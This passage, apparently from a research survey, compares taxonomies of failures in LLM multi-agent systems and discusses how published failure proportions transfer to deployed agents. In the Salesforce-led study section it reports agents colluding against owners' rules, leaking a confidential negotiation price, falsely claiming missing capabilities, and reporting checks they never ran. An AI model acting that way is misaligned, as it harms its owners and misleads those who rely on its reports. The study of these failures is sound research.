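The adapted profile is also no longer comparable with the Berkeley one. MAST puts step repetition under system design issues, but Dong and colleagues count it as a planning failure if the agent lacked a new plan and as a verification failure if the agent didn't notice that its action had no effect. These two kinds of repetition account for 46% of the genuine failures. Without the 36 actions that had no effect, verification would make up 10% of the failures instead of 39%.

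Unclassified failures limit which conclusions are safe. Here, verification leads planning by five failures, but eight are too ambiguous to classify. If all eight were planning failures, planning would lead. Execution would still come third even if all eight were execution failures. In general, if a category has a share $s$ of all failures and a share $u$ remains unclassified, the category's true share is between $s$ and $s + u$.

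### Failures in papers and on GitHub

MAST fits much less well when the failures come from sources other than multi-agent benchmark traces. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 failure episodes from 467 bug reports and proposed code changes in 229 GitHub repositories. Each episode describes a single fault, and the systems include single agents as well as teams.

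The three University of Birmingham researchers first labelled the records from papers without preset categories, merging labels for the same mechanism and splitting labels that covered failures needing different remedies. They then applied the resulting categories to the GitHub episodes, adding a new type only when several records showed a mechanism that no existing type covered. The finished taxonomy has 65 types.

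Of the 65 types, those with no counterpart in MAST accounted for 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the paper records. Each of the 14 MAST modes matched at least one of the 65 types, and MAST's categories for how agents coordinate were finer.

The researchers also checked 50 random episodes one by one and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. The interval for that share runs from 65% to 87%, a clear majority even at the lower end. Counting the episodes whose type had no MAST counterpart had given 33. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 episodes, a kappa of about 0.32. The totals imply that ten episodes fitted no MAST mode when read individually, although their type had a counterpart, and that four fitted a mode although their type had none. Comparing only the names and definitions in two taxonomies can therefore get the fit wrong for many individual failures.

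Papers and GitHub have similar proportions of leftovers but very different failures:

| | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Type has no MAST counterpart | 67% | 63% |
| Failure arose while the agent was carrying out the task | 31% | 77% |
| Failure involved performing an action, such as a tool call | 17% | 65% |
| External service or tool failed | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misused a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
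| Agent planned badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Agent misinterpreted what it perceived | 8.6% | 1.0% |

Nearly half of the GitHub episodes, 568, had causes outside the agent, such as a service that was down. MAST's focus on agents' behaviour explains why many of these don't fit, but not the whole gap. Even if MAST had no counterpart for any of these episodes or the ten with mixed causes, the 63% without a counterpart would still include at least 170 failures by the agents themselves.

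The same symptom can have a cause inside or outside the agent. An agent that ignores an error message and keeps retrying a bad request is itself at fault. If the request is valid but the service is unavailable, the trace may look much the same, but changing the agent's prompt will not restore the service. An annotator could mark step repetition in both cases. Li and colleagues inspected 50 episodes for fixes and found visible ones in 17. Ten of these were external failures, and developers had fixed all of them outside the agent. The other seven were agent failures, and developers had fixed four of them in the agent itself.

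Because 63% of the GitHub episodes have no MAST counterpart, the Berkeley proportions don't apply to the whole collection. Even if the other 37% split exactly as the Berkeley labels do, system design issues would account for only 16% of all episodes.

Li and colleagues warn that the Birmingham percentages may also differ from general failure rates, because they reflect what people report and can observe. A developer is more likely to file a bug report about a broken interface than about a poor plan, which may leave no error message. The contrast between papers and GitHub persisted when the researchers gave every repository equal weight or left out the ten largest, so it doesn't come from a few big projects, but it could still come from differences in reporting rather than in the failures themselves.

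In another test that MAST's users could copy, the researchers froze the taxonomy and applied it to 69 failures from 12 later papers. All but one, a case of "context collapse", fitted an existing type. This is encouraging, but the 65 types include general labels for failures whose details are unclear, and these labels can fit almost any failure. On GitHub, 77 episodes received the general label for external failures. Researchers who look for failures that fit no category should count those under general labels separately.

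### Agents that act for different owners

MAST also assumes that the agents belong to one team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Salesforce, examined agents that work for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had private instructions, documents and tools, and could reach the others only through messages. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents used 2026 models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in Codex, and Grok 4.6 in Cursor.

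The researchers tagged events automatically, coded the traces freely, and checked important claims against logs of what the agents had actually done. They arrived at 20 failure modes and compared each with MAST. Five occur in both settings, six are more acute versions of MAST modes, and two change their meaning. The remaining seven have no MAST analogue:

| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
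| Wording-driven discovery | An agent contacts another only if the task names what the other agent has |
| Undiscovered capability | An agent wrongly concludes that it cannot do something |
| Confident false missing | An agent declares a document unavailable without asking the agent that has it |
| Inconsistent cross-party record | Two parties file records that should match but don't |
| Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace a filed action back to its authorisation |
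| Collusion against the mechanism | Agents cooperate to defeat rules that their owners rely on |
| Temporal-validity failure | An agent acts on an approval that has expired or is not yet valid |

Some of these failures clearly require agents with separate owners. For example, buyers can't collude against a seller who is on their own team. Others are gaps in MAST that could appear in any system, even one with a single agent. In one run, an agent reported that it had no web access because its built-in browsing tool was blocked, although it could have fetched the page with a shell command.

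The two modes that change meaning are harder to handle, because an annotator can easily apply the MAST definition and still reach the wrong verdict. MAST counts withholding information as a failure, but a negotiator is supposed to keep its owner's lowest acceptable price secret. In a commercial lease negotiation, the seller's agent revealed that price, $350,000, despite instructions to protect it. The run passed every check on the outcome, and MAST's definition of withholding would not count the disclosure as a failure.

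Shekkizhar and colleagues also argue that three MAST modes (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. But their own findings include what looks like step repetition. Some agents kept asking the same peer for something after hearing that it was unavailable, and some teams asked each other questions in endless loops. Anyone who plans to exclude a mode as impossible should first check the traces for counterexamples.

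### A failure that did not vary

The Salesforce-led study also has the best evidence that some failures persist across frameworks, tasks and models. The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, and they checked each other's work when the task's rules required it. On a web search task, one agent relied on quotations that others had sent and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sources. Its answer was correct, so the score did not show that the check was missing.

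This finding covers three harnesses, five models and both cooperative and competitive tasks, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one system. But it rests on a narrow definition of checking. For example, a shopping agent noticed that a merchant's story about low stock conflicted with a public shipping board and asked the merchant to explain. It then accepted the explanation and bought nothing. The researchers also relied heavily on automated tagging, which they acknowledge may have missed failures. It might also have missed a few successful checks.

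A failure that is equally common in two systems can make up different shares of their labels. If agents skip a check in every trace, that failure makes up half of the labels in a system with two labels per trace, but a fifth in a system with five. A builder can reasonably expect agents to skip such checks unless something forces them to, without expecting verification failures to make up a particular percentage of the labels.

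Other failures in the same study varied a great deal. When prompts encouraged buyers to collude, some models did so in almost every market and others consistently refused. Lead agents in larger teams more often filed their work before receiving all the replies. Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims only about which failures occur, not how often, partly because they ran each model only in a harness that suited it.

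### Generating new categories for each system

Researchers can build a taxonomy from each system's own traces instead of adapting a general one. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on MAST, automate this with a method called AdaMAST. Language models read the traces, identify the agents' roles and propose failure codes under three fixed headings: system-level, role-specific and domain-specific. The models then merge duplicate codes and remove those without evidence.

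Four language-model annotators next apply the codes to traces the generator has not seen. The method accepts the taxonomy once the annotators' average kappa reaches 0.75 and the codes cover enough of the failures. The kappa measures agreement on broad areas of failure, not on individual codes. The researchers note that passing this test shows that annotators can apply the codes consistently, not that the codes are correct. They therefore also compared generated codes with expert labels on 117 traces. Agreement with the experts was 0.68, compared with 0.52 when the same annotators used an existing hand-made taxonomy.

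The resulting taxonomies differ greatly:

| Tasks | System-level codes | Role-specific codes | Domain-specific codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (competitive programming) | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| TheoremQA (university mathematics) | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| OlympiadBench, first version | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| OlympiadBench, final version | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The Frontier-CS pipeline has 13 role codes because its agents specialise as solvers, reviewers and classifiers, while the TheoremQA pipeline has none because it doesn't divide roles this way. The TheoremQA pipeline's most frequent failure is stopping in the middle of a derivation and giving an intermediate result as the answer, a description that is more informative to a developer than "premature termination".

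Failure profiles based on different taxonomies can't be compared. Across six domains, the average overlap between two taxonomies was 0.14, measured as the number of shared codes divided by the number of distinct codes across the two. Two taxonomies with 20 codes each would share about five. When the researchers reduced the codes to a common set of general failures, such as loops and format violations, the overlap rose to 0.50.

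The three fixed headings show where a developer should intervene, but they are a poor basis for comparing percentages between taxonomies. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues argue that the headings keep the taxonomies comparable, but TheoremQA's role-specific share is zero by construction, which raises its other two shares. A heading with many narrow codes can also receive more labels than one with a few broad codes.

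Even one system's failure profile may not be comparable over time. During the OlympiadBench experiment, software repeatedly redesigned the agents and AdaMAST updated the codes, while the share of labels that were role-specific rose from 39.8% to 46.9%. New roles, new codes and changes in behaviour could each have contributed to the rise.

Generated codes are slightly more useful than MAST for improving a system. With GPT-5 in SWE-agent, reminders based on AdaMAST's generated codes led to 35 correct fixes out of 50, compared with 34 for MAST's list of named failures, 30 for unstructured reflection and 25 without reminders. In Claude Code, success rates over 150 sessions were 70.7% with AdaMAST, 67.3% with MAST and 64.0% without reminders.

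### Choosing between fixed, extended and system-specific categories

The right choice depends on the purpose of the profile and the number of leftovers:

| Situation | Categories to use | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems, with few leftovers | Fixed: the 14 MAST modes, unchanged | The share of leftovers and any modes that cannot occur |
| Comparing systems, with many leftovers or a recurring failure that has no mode | Extended: the 14 modes plus new ones | One profile for the original modes and one for all modes |
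| Finding and repairing faults in one system | System-specific | The version of the categories behind each profile |

The acceptable number of failures that fit no category depends on the size of the difference being compared. If System A has a larger share of verification failures than System B, the ranking holds as long as B's share of uncategorized failures is smaller than the gap, even if they were all verification failures. With a gap of 15 points, 5% uncategorized failures in B could not reverse the ranking, but 20% could.

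Researchers who extend MAST, as Ma and colleagues did to cover agent capability and error propagation, should keep the original definitions unchanged and put new modes in separate categories. Adding modes lowers the label shares of the old ones but doesn't change their prevalence, as long as annotators apply the old definitions as before. Prevalence is therefore the better measure for comparing an extended profile with an earlier one.

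If most failures fit none of MAST's categories, as in the GitHub collection, extending MAST makes little sense, and a broader taxonomy such as the Birmingham one is a better starting point. A team that uses system-specific codes for daily debugging can label a random sample of its traces with the fixed modes when it needs to compare its system with others. To measure whether a repair worked, it should relabel the traces from before and after the repair with the same version of its codes.

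## Judging whether published proportions carry over to deployed systems

The MAST categories can suit a deployed system well even if the published proportions are badly wrong for it. Organisations that run agents for real users often write their own software, give agents narrow tasks and have people check the results. Each of these choices changes which failures can occur and which remain to be counted. Operators usually keep their traces private, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, engineers' accounts and benchmarks. This evidence supports using the categories as a list of faults to look for, but gives little reason to expect the same percentages.

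### How deployed systems differ from the ones studied

The broadest evidence about agents in real use comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, including several who also worked on MAST, interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot.

| | Berkeley sample | Deployed systems |
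|---|---|---|
| Software | Seven open-source systems | Custom code in 17 of 20 case studies |
| Order of work | From fixed phases to free planning | Fixed workflow in 16 of 20 case studies |
| People during the run | None | A person steps in after at most ten steps in 68% of surveyed systems |
| Checking | Tests, reference answers or researchers | People check results in 74% of surveyed systems |
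| Base models | GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families | Closed models in 17 of 20 case studies, and more than one model in 59% of surveyed systems |

The survey questions were optional, and some of these percentages come from few answers: 60 about steps, 31 about checking and 22 about the number of models. However, 61% of the surveyed systems use a framework from outside the organisation, most often LangChain or LangGraph, so custom code may be typical mainly of the larger or more mature teams that agreed to interviews. Either way, few deployed systems are likely to share ChatDev's stopping rule, which probably produced many of ChatDev's labels for repeated steps.

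Deployed agents also tend to have narrower tasks. One system in the case studies prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to complete each step but cannot change the sequence. It therefore has little opportunity to drift off the task or fail to notice that the job is finished, but it can still get a step wrong.

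Some deployed systems have only one agent. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then found that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for about a third of the Berkeley labels, but several of its modes cannot occur in a single-agent system.

Human review changes which failures are counted. A person who steps in after ten steps can end a loop early, and repeated steps and missed stopping points make up 28% of the Berkeley labels. Review can also keep an agent's failure from harming the service. In one case study, an agent suggests how to handle a technical incident and an engineer carries out the suggestion, so a bad suggestion does no harm if the engineer rejects it. Two operators with identical agents could report very different failure profiles if one counted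 rejected suggestions and the other counted only harm to the service.

Some failures take a long time to notice. A coding agent gets quick feedback from compilers and tests, but a mistake by an agent handling insurance may be noticed only after it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. An operator who counts failures each week will miss many such mistakes and underestimate how common verification failures are.

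Live tools add faults that small programming tasks rarely produce. In five of the 20 case studies, older company systems and their security or compliance rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a related problem in Claude's Research feature, in which a lead agent sends several subagents to search in parallel. The agents run for a long time and build on earlier results, so a brief tool failure can ruin a run. Anthropic added automatic retries and regular checkpoints so that a run can resume. It also found that telling an agent about a broken tool and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well.

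The base model can change while a system is in use. Pan and colleagues describe a team that had to keep older models running because newer ones broke its workflow. Anthropic moves users gradually from one version of its research system to the next, so both versions run at the same time. A month of logs from such a service can include runs from two versions with different failure profiles.

### Faults that developers repair before anyone counts them

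A published benchmark study usually counts the failures of a system as released. The operator of a deployed system fixes the worst early failures before most users arrive, so a later count includes only the failures that remain.

Anthropic reports that early versions of its research system created 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and let agents distract each other with too many updates. In one run, the lead agent gave its subagents only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

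Anthropic fixed such faults mainly by changing the prompts. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear task boundaries. The prompt also includes rules for matching effort to the task, with one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten subagents used only for complex research. Human testers found that the agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources. Adding advice about source quality to the prompts helped.

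An annotator applying MAST would probably have marked many missed stopping points and misunderstood instructions in the early system, and presumably fewer in the released version. The post gives no failure counts for either version, so the size of the change is unknown. It does show that a deployed system's mix of failures depends partly on which ones its developers noticed and found easy to fix.

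### Why counts from real use are scarce

Outside researchers often can't see a deployed system's traces. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues tested Manus, a commercial agent, on ProgramDev and found that it completed 60% of the tasks. They could not label its failures, because Manus did not provide full traces or disclose its base model. Any mix of failures could account for the other 40%. They also labelled OpenManus, the open-source project modelled on Manus, but its tendency to repeat steps could come from its own code or from GPT-4o, so this tendency is not evidence about Manus.

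Confidentiality also limits what operators can examine. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the deployed systems retrieved confidential data. Anthropic traces how its research agents make decisions and interact, but protects users' privacy by not monitoring the contents of individual conversations. An operator could use such records to detect that an agent keeps calling the same tool, but they would be much less useful for judging whether an agent withheld information or approved a wrong answer, which requires reading the messages.

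Three quarters of the teams in the case studies also evaluated their agents without a fixed set of tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions. An A/B test can show which version users prefer without showing how often either version repeats a step.

The case studies report three recurring reliability problems from real use. Seven teams lacked tests that covered enough of their agent's work, five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, and five had trouble with older systems and their rules. These are counts of teams that described a problem, not of runs that failed. The sample also favours successful systems whose owners were willing to talk. Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence about practice, not as fixed estimates of prevalence, and are pursuing direct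 audits of deployed systems as follow-up work.

### Failures in workflows built on Dify and Coze

A larger set of labelled failures comes from Dify and Coze, two platforms that many businesses use, where users build agent systems by connecting blocks on a screen. In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied ten workflows on these platforms. They call their 307 failures "real-world", but 293 (about 95%) come from their own runs on test inputs and only 14 from cases that users had shared publicly.

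| Task | Failed test runs on Dify | Failed test runs on Coze |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning (same test set) | 31 of 180 | 28 of 180 |
| Deep research (same test set) | 26 of 182 | 25 of 182 |
| Product questions (different test sets) | 17 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Code generation | 21 of 163 | |
| Program repair | 62 of 100 | |
| Market research | | 29 of 100 |
| Industry analysis | | 20 of 100 |
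| All test runs | 157 of 725 | 136 of 662 |
| Failures shared by users | 5 | 9 |

Dify and Coze had almost the same failure rates on the two test sets that both were given. Their totals of 162 failures for Dify and 145 for Coze therefore reflect the choice of tasks at least as much as the platforms. Program repair accounted for 62 of Dify's failures. With 50 repair tasks instead of 100, program repair would have contributed about half as many failures to any pooled breakdown.

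Three annotators looked for the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, then identified the cause. Most causes lay within a single agent, and the two most common of these were limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning and poorly written prompts. Fewer causes lay in the structure of the workflow, where the most common were missing input checks and badly chosen dependencies between steps. Platform causes, such as network trouble or an unavailable service, were the rarest.

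The GitHub study from the University of Birmingham found almost the opposite, attributing nearly half of its episodes to causes outside the agent. The two studies define their categories differently, but how they collected failures probably matters more. Outages tend to prompt bug reports, but a researcher who runs a few hundred tests may seldom encounter an outage. Neither figure reliably estimates how often outages cause failures for users.

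The platform study also shows that an operator's error log can point to the wrong step if it records only the final error. In 32% of the failures, the problem became visible at a different step from the one where it began. In the researchers' example, a workflow produced a travel plan that didn't account for the user's time limit. The fault lay several steps earlier, in a planning prompt that didn't tell the agent to consider such limits when dividing up the task.

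Ma and colleagues then had a team of repair agents try to fix the workflows. When the agents knew both the location and the cause of a failure, they fixed 66.8% of failures, but 2.8% of the inputs that had previously worked then failed. Without that information, they fixed 16.3% of failures, and 13.9% of the previously working inputs failed. Some of these new failures may be due to variation between runs, but the difference between conditions suggests that repairs made without this information replace old faults with new ones.

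Faults within a single agent, such as a badly formatted answer, were generally easier to fix than faults in control logic or in the division of the task. These structural faults may therefore make up a larger proportion of the faults in a system that developers have maintained for a year than in a new one. That prediction is uncertain, because failures that began at a language-model step were also among the harder to repair.

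### What injected faults can and cannot measure

Gupta (2025) took a different approach in *ReliabilityBench*, deliberately introducing faults while single agents worked on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Some of the agents' tool calls timed out, were refused because requests came too quickly, or returned incomplete or wrongly structured data. The full experiment had 1,280 runs and used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Although the faults imitate those in production, the results are still benchmark evidence.

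The type of agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 visible faults, and the type that also reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. With so few faults, the difference could be chance. The paper also names rate limits as the most damaging fault, because success was 2.5 percentage points lower with them than with a mixture of faults. With only 80 runs per condition, that is a difference of two runs.

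Gupta's experiment can show what an agent does once a tool has failed, but not how often tools fail in practice, because Gupta set the fault rates. An operator could combine the agent's recovery rate with the fault rate in its own logs. Suppose 2% of a deployed system's tool calls fail and its agent recovers from 81% of the faults, as the first agent did. About 0.4% of calls would then end in an unrecovered fault. At the benchmark's medium setting, where 15% to 20% of calls fail, the same recovery rate would leave 3% to 4% unrecovered. Tool faults would look like a far larger part of the agent's failures in the benchmark than in use, even though the agent behaved the same way.

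### The case for carrying the results over

The best argument for transfer is that similar failures appear in very different systems. The clearest example is poor checking, which appears in the Berkeley traces, the outage investigations, the Salesforce-led study and accounts of real use. Anthropic, drawing partly on its work with teams that deploy agents, reports that the main weakness of agents that check other agents' work is that they declare success after running one or two tests and seeing them pass. Anthropic also describes teams whose agents lost context at every handoff. In one of its experiments, agents with separate roles for planning, coding, testing and reviewing used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

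MAST's definitions also carry over reasonably well, as the test on two unseen systems showed. Before seeing any data from a new system, a builder can therefore expect some incorrect verification, and can then use MAST's definition to look for it.

Even when no other figures exist, the 44/32/24 average over several kinds of system helps with a decision only if individual systems are fairly close to it. ChatDev and MetaGPT were far from it, in opposite directions, when both used Qwen on the same programming tasks. A builder who planned repairs around the average would have had the wrong priority for MetaGPT and would have greatly overestimated verification failures in ChatDev.

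### The case against carrying the proportions over

Researchers have varied the framework, the task and the base model, and the proportions of failures changed substantially with each. A deployed system usually differs from the Berkeley sample in all three at once. It also has people who intervene and developers who repair faults, and researchers did not test the effect of either in the matched comparisons.

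Jarmak (2026), in the book-length guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly warns that the distribution of failures reported by Lu and colleagues, in whose study about half of the runs failed, is "not a base-rate estimate for frontier coding agents". It describes failures with the tasks, systems and permissions studied, at that success rate. Agents working on a company's own code, with different tools and review procedures, may fail in different ways. Although Jarmak's warning is about Lu and colleagues' study, the reasoning applies equally to the Berkeley percentages from MAST.

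Jarmak also reports that her first set of categories for labelling coding agents' runs left out the failures that turned out to dominate those runs, although public taxonomies covered related ones. She had to rebuild the categories from her own traces. The public version of her data contains no labels, so nobody else can check the counts. She presents the case only as an illustration.

Repeated findings of a failure mode across systems are good evidence that it will occur in a new one, but little evidence of whether it will account for 5% or 50% of the failures there. A published proportion is a useful estimate only when the deployed system closely resembles the one studied, with the same framework, similar tasks and the same base model. Even then, operators should check it against a sample of their own runs.

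### Estimating a deployment's own profile

An operator can start by sorting a few weeks of user requests into task types and recording what fraction of runs each type makes up. The types should separate tasks that differ in ways likely to affect failures, such as whether the agent can test its answer and which tools it needs.

Anthropic published a rough breakdown of how people use its Research feature. The five largest uses were developing software systems (10%), writing professional and technical content (8%), planning business growth (8%), academic research and teaching materials (7%), and checking information about people, places or organisations (5%). Together these account for only 38% of use. A failure profile from programming benchmarks would be relevant to about a tenth of what people did with the system, and a profile from any other single type of task would cover even less.

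The next step is to sample both successful and failed runs. Successful runs show which faults the system survives, and some apparent successes are undetected failures. Jarmak recommends including runs that seemed to succeed but whose results nobody verified, and runs that succeeded only after an unexplained retry. The sample should also include runs that a person corrected or stopped.

A simple random sample may contain too few failures to be useful. Jarmak gives the example of a system that produces 950 routine results, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and a checker that missed one of them would appear to catch only half of all defects. The solution is to sample failures more heavily and then correct for the oversampling.

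Suppose a deployment has 900 successful runs and 100 failed ones, and annotators label 50 of each. They find step repetition in 5 of the successful runs and 30 of the failed ones. The sample rate of 35% is too high an estimate for the deployment, because failed runs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the deployment. Weighting each group by its share of the deployment gives (0.9 × 10%) + (0.1 × 60%), or 15%.

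People should label the first batch. Jarmak suggests about 100 traces, but notes that this number is an untested convention. This batch mainly tests whether the definitions work. An LLM annotator can then label more traces if it agrees well with people on a separate sample. If the operator later changes the definition of a failure mode, it has to check the agreement for that mode again.

Language models are much less dependable at identifying causes. In the platform study, a model named the right cause 45.6% of the time when it received a list of possible causes and the location of each failure, and 9.6% of the time when it received neither. An operator can reasonably let a model flag that an agent repeated a step, but a person should decide whether the prompt, the base model or a broken tool was responsible before anyone redesigns the system.

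An operator comparing its results with a published study should use prevalence rather than label shares, with an interval around each estimate. Both prevalences should come from the same kind of runs, because prevalence is usually higher among failed runs than among all runs.

The case for fixing a failure depends on its consequences as well as its frequency. A rare mistake in an insurance decision may be more serious than a common tool error from which the agent always recovers. The operator can record each failure's consequences alongside its label, for example as staff time or money lost.

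The operator should repeat the exercise after each change of base model, using the same definitions and, where possible, the same tasks. Anthropic found that even minor changes to its lead agent could unpredictably alter how the subagents behaved. The operator should therefore record the model, prompt and software version that produced each trace, especially if old and new versions run side by side.

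### Reweighting published rates by task

If a study reports separate rates for several types of task, an operator can combine them according to its own task mix. Let $w_t$ be the fraction of the deployment's runs that belong to task type $t$, and let $r_{tk}$ be the number of labels per trace in category $k$ for that type. The expected number of labels per trace in the deployment is

$$r_k = \sum_t w_t\, r_{tk}$$

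The same formula works for prevalence but not for label shares, which also depend on how many labels each type's traces receive.

Suppose a company runs AG2 as a mathematics tutor, and about 70% of the questions resemble the school problems in GSM while 30% resemble the competition problems in OlympiadBench. AG2's published rates for the two benchmarks give an expected (0.7 × 0.53) + (0.3 × 1.19) = 0.73 system design labels per trace. The same calculation gives 1.29 for inter-agent misalignment and 0.46 for task verification. Dividing each by the total of 2.48 gives shares of about 29% for system design, 52% for inter-agent misalignment and 19% for task verification, far from the pooled Berkeley figures of 44%, 32% and 24%.

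The next table shows how much the answer changes with the inputs. The last row uses 0.33 as GSM's inter-agent rate, in case the published figure is a misprint.

| Assumption | Labels per trace | Label shares |
|---|---|---|
| 70% GSM-like tasks, published rates | 0.73 / 1.29 / 0.46 | 29 / 52 / 19 |
| 50% GSM-like tasks, published rates | 0.86 / 1.27 / 0.52 | 32 / 48 / 20 |
| 70% GSM-like tasks, GSM inter-agent rate of 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.59 / 0.46 | 41 / 33 / 26 |

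A sizeable error in the task mix hardly changes the result, but changing one doubtful digit in the published rates lowers inter-agent misalignment from about half of the labels to a third. The company should therefore label some of its own runs on school problems before spending money on better communication between agents.

Reweighting corrects only for a different mix of tasks. It assumes that each task type has the same failure profile in the deployment as in the study. This assumption fails if the company uses a newer base model, gives the agents other tools, or has a teacher step in when a conversation goes wrong. It can also fail when the tasks look the same. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta reworded requests and added irrelevant details and corrections without changing what the agent had to achieve, and the success rate of agents using Gemini fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Students' own wording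 may cause failures that neatly written benchmark problems do not.

A company can test whether the published rates apply to its system by checking a small sample of traces from each task type. If the published rates imply 0.37 verification labels per trace on school problems and the company finds 0.8 in its own traces, it should use its own rate for that type. A match on one type is only weak evidence that the rates hold for the others, because a new tool or model may affect hard problems more than easy ones.

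If some tasks have no published rate, the operator can calculate a range for the prevalence of a failure mode. Suppose the mode appears in 30% of runs for the task types with known rates, and these types make up 80% of the deployment's runs. They contribute 24 percentage points to the overall prevalence. The remaining 20% of runs could add from zero to 20 points, so the overall prevalence lies between 24% and 44%. If that range is too wide for the decision, the operator should label runs from the unmeasured tasks first.
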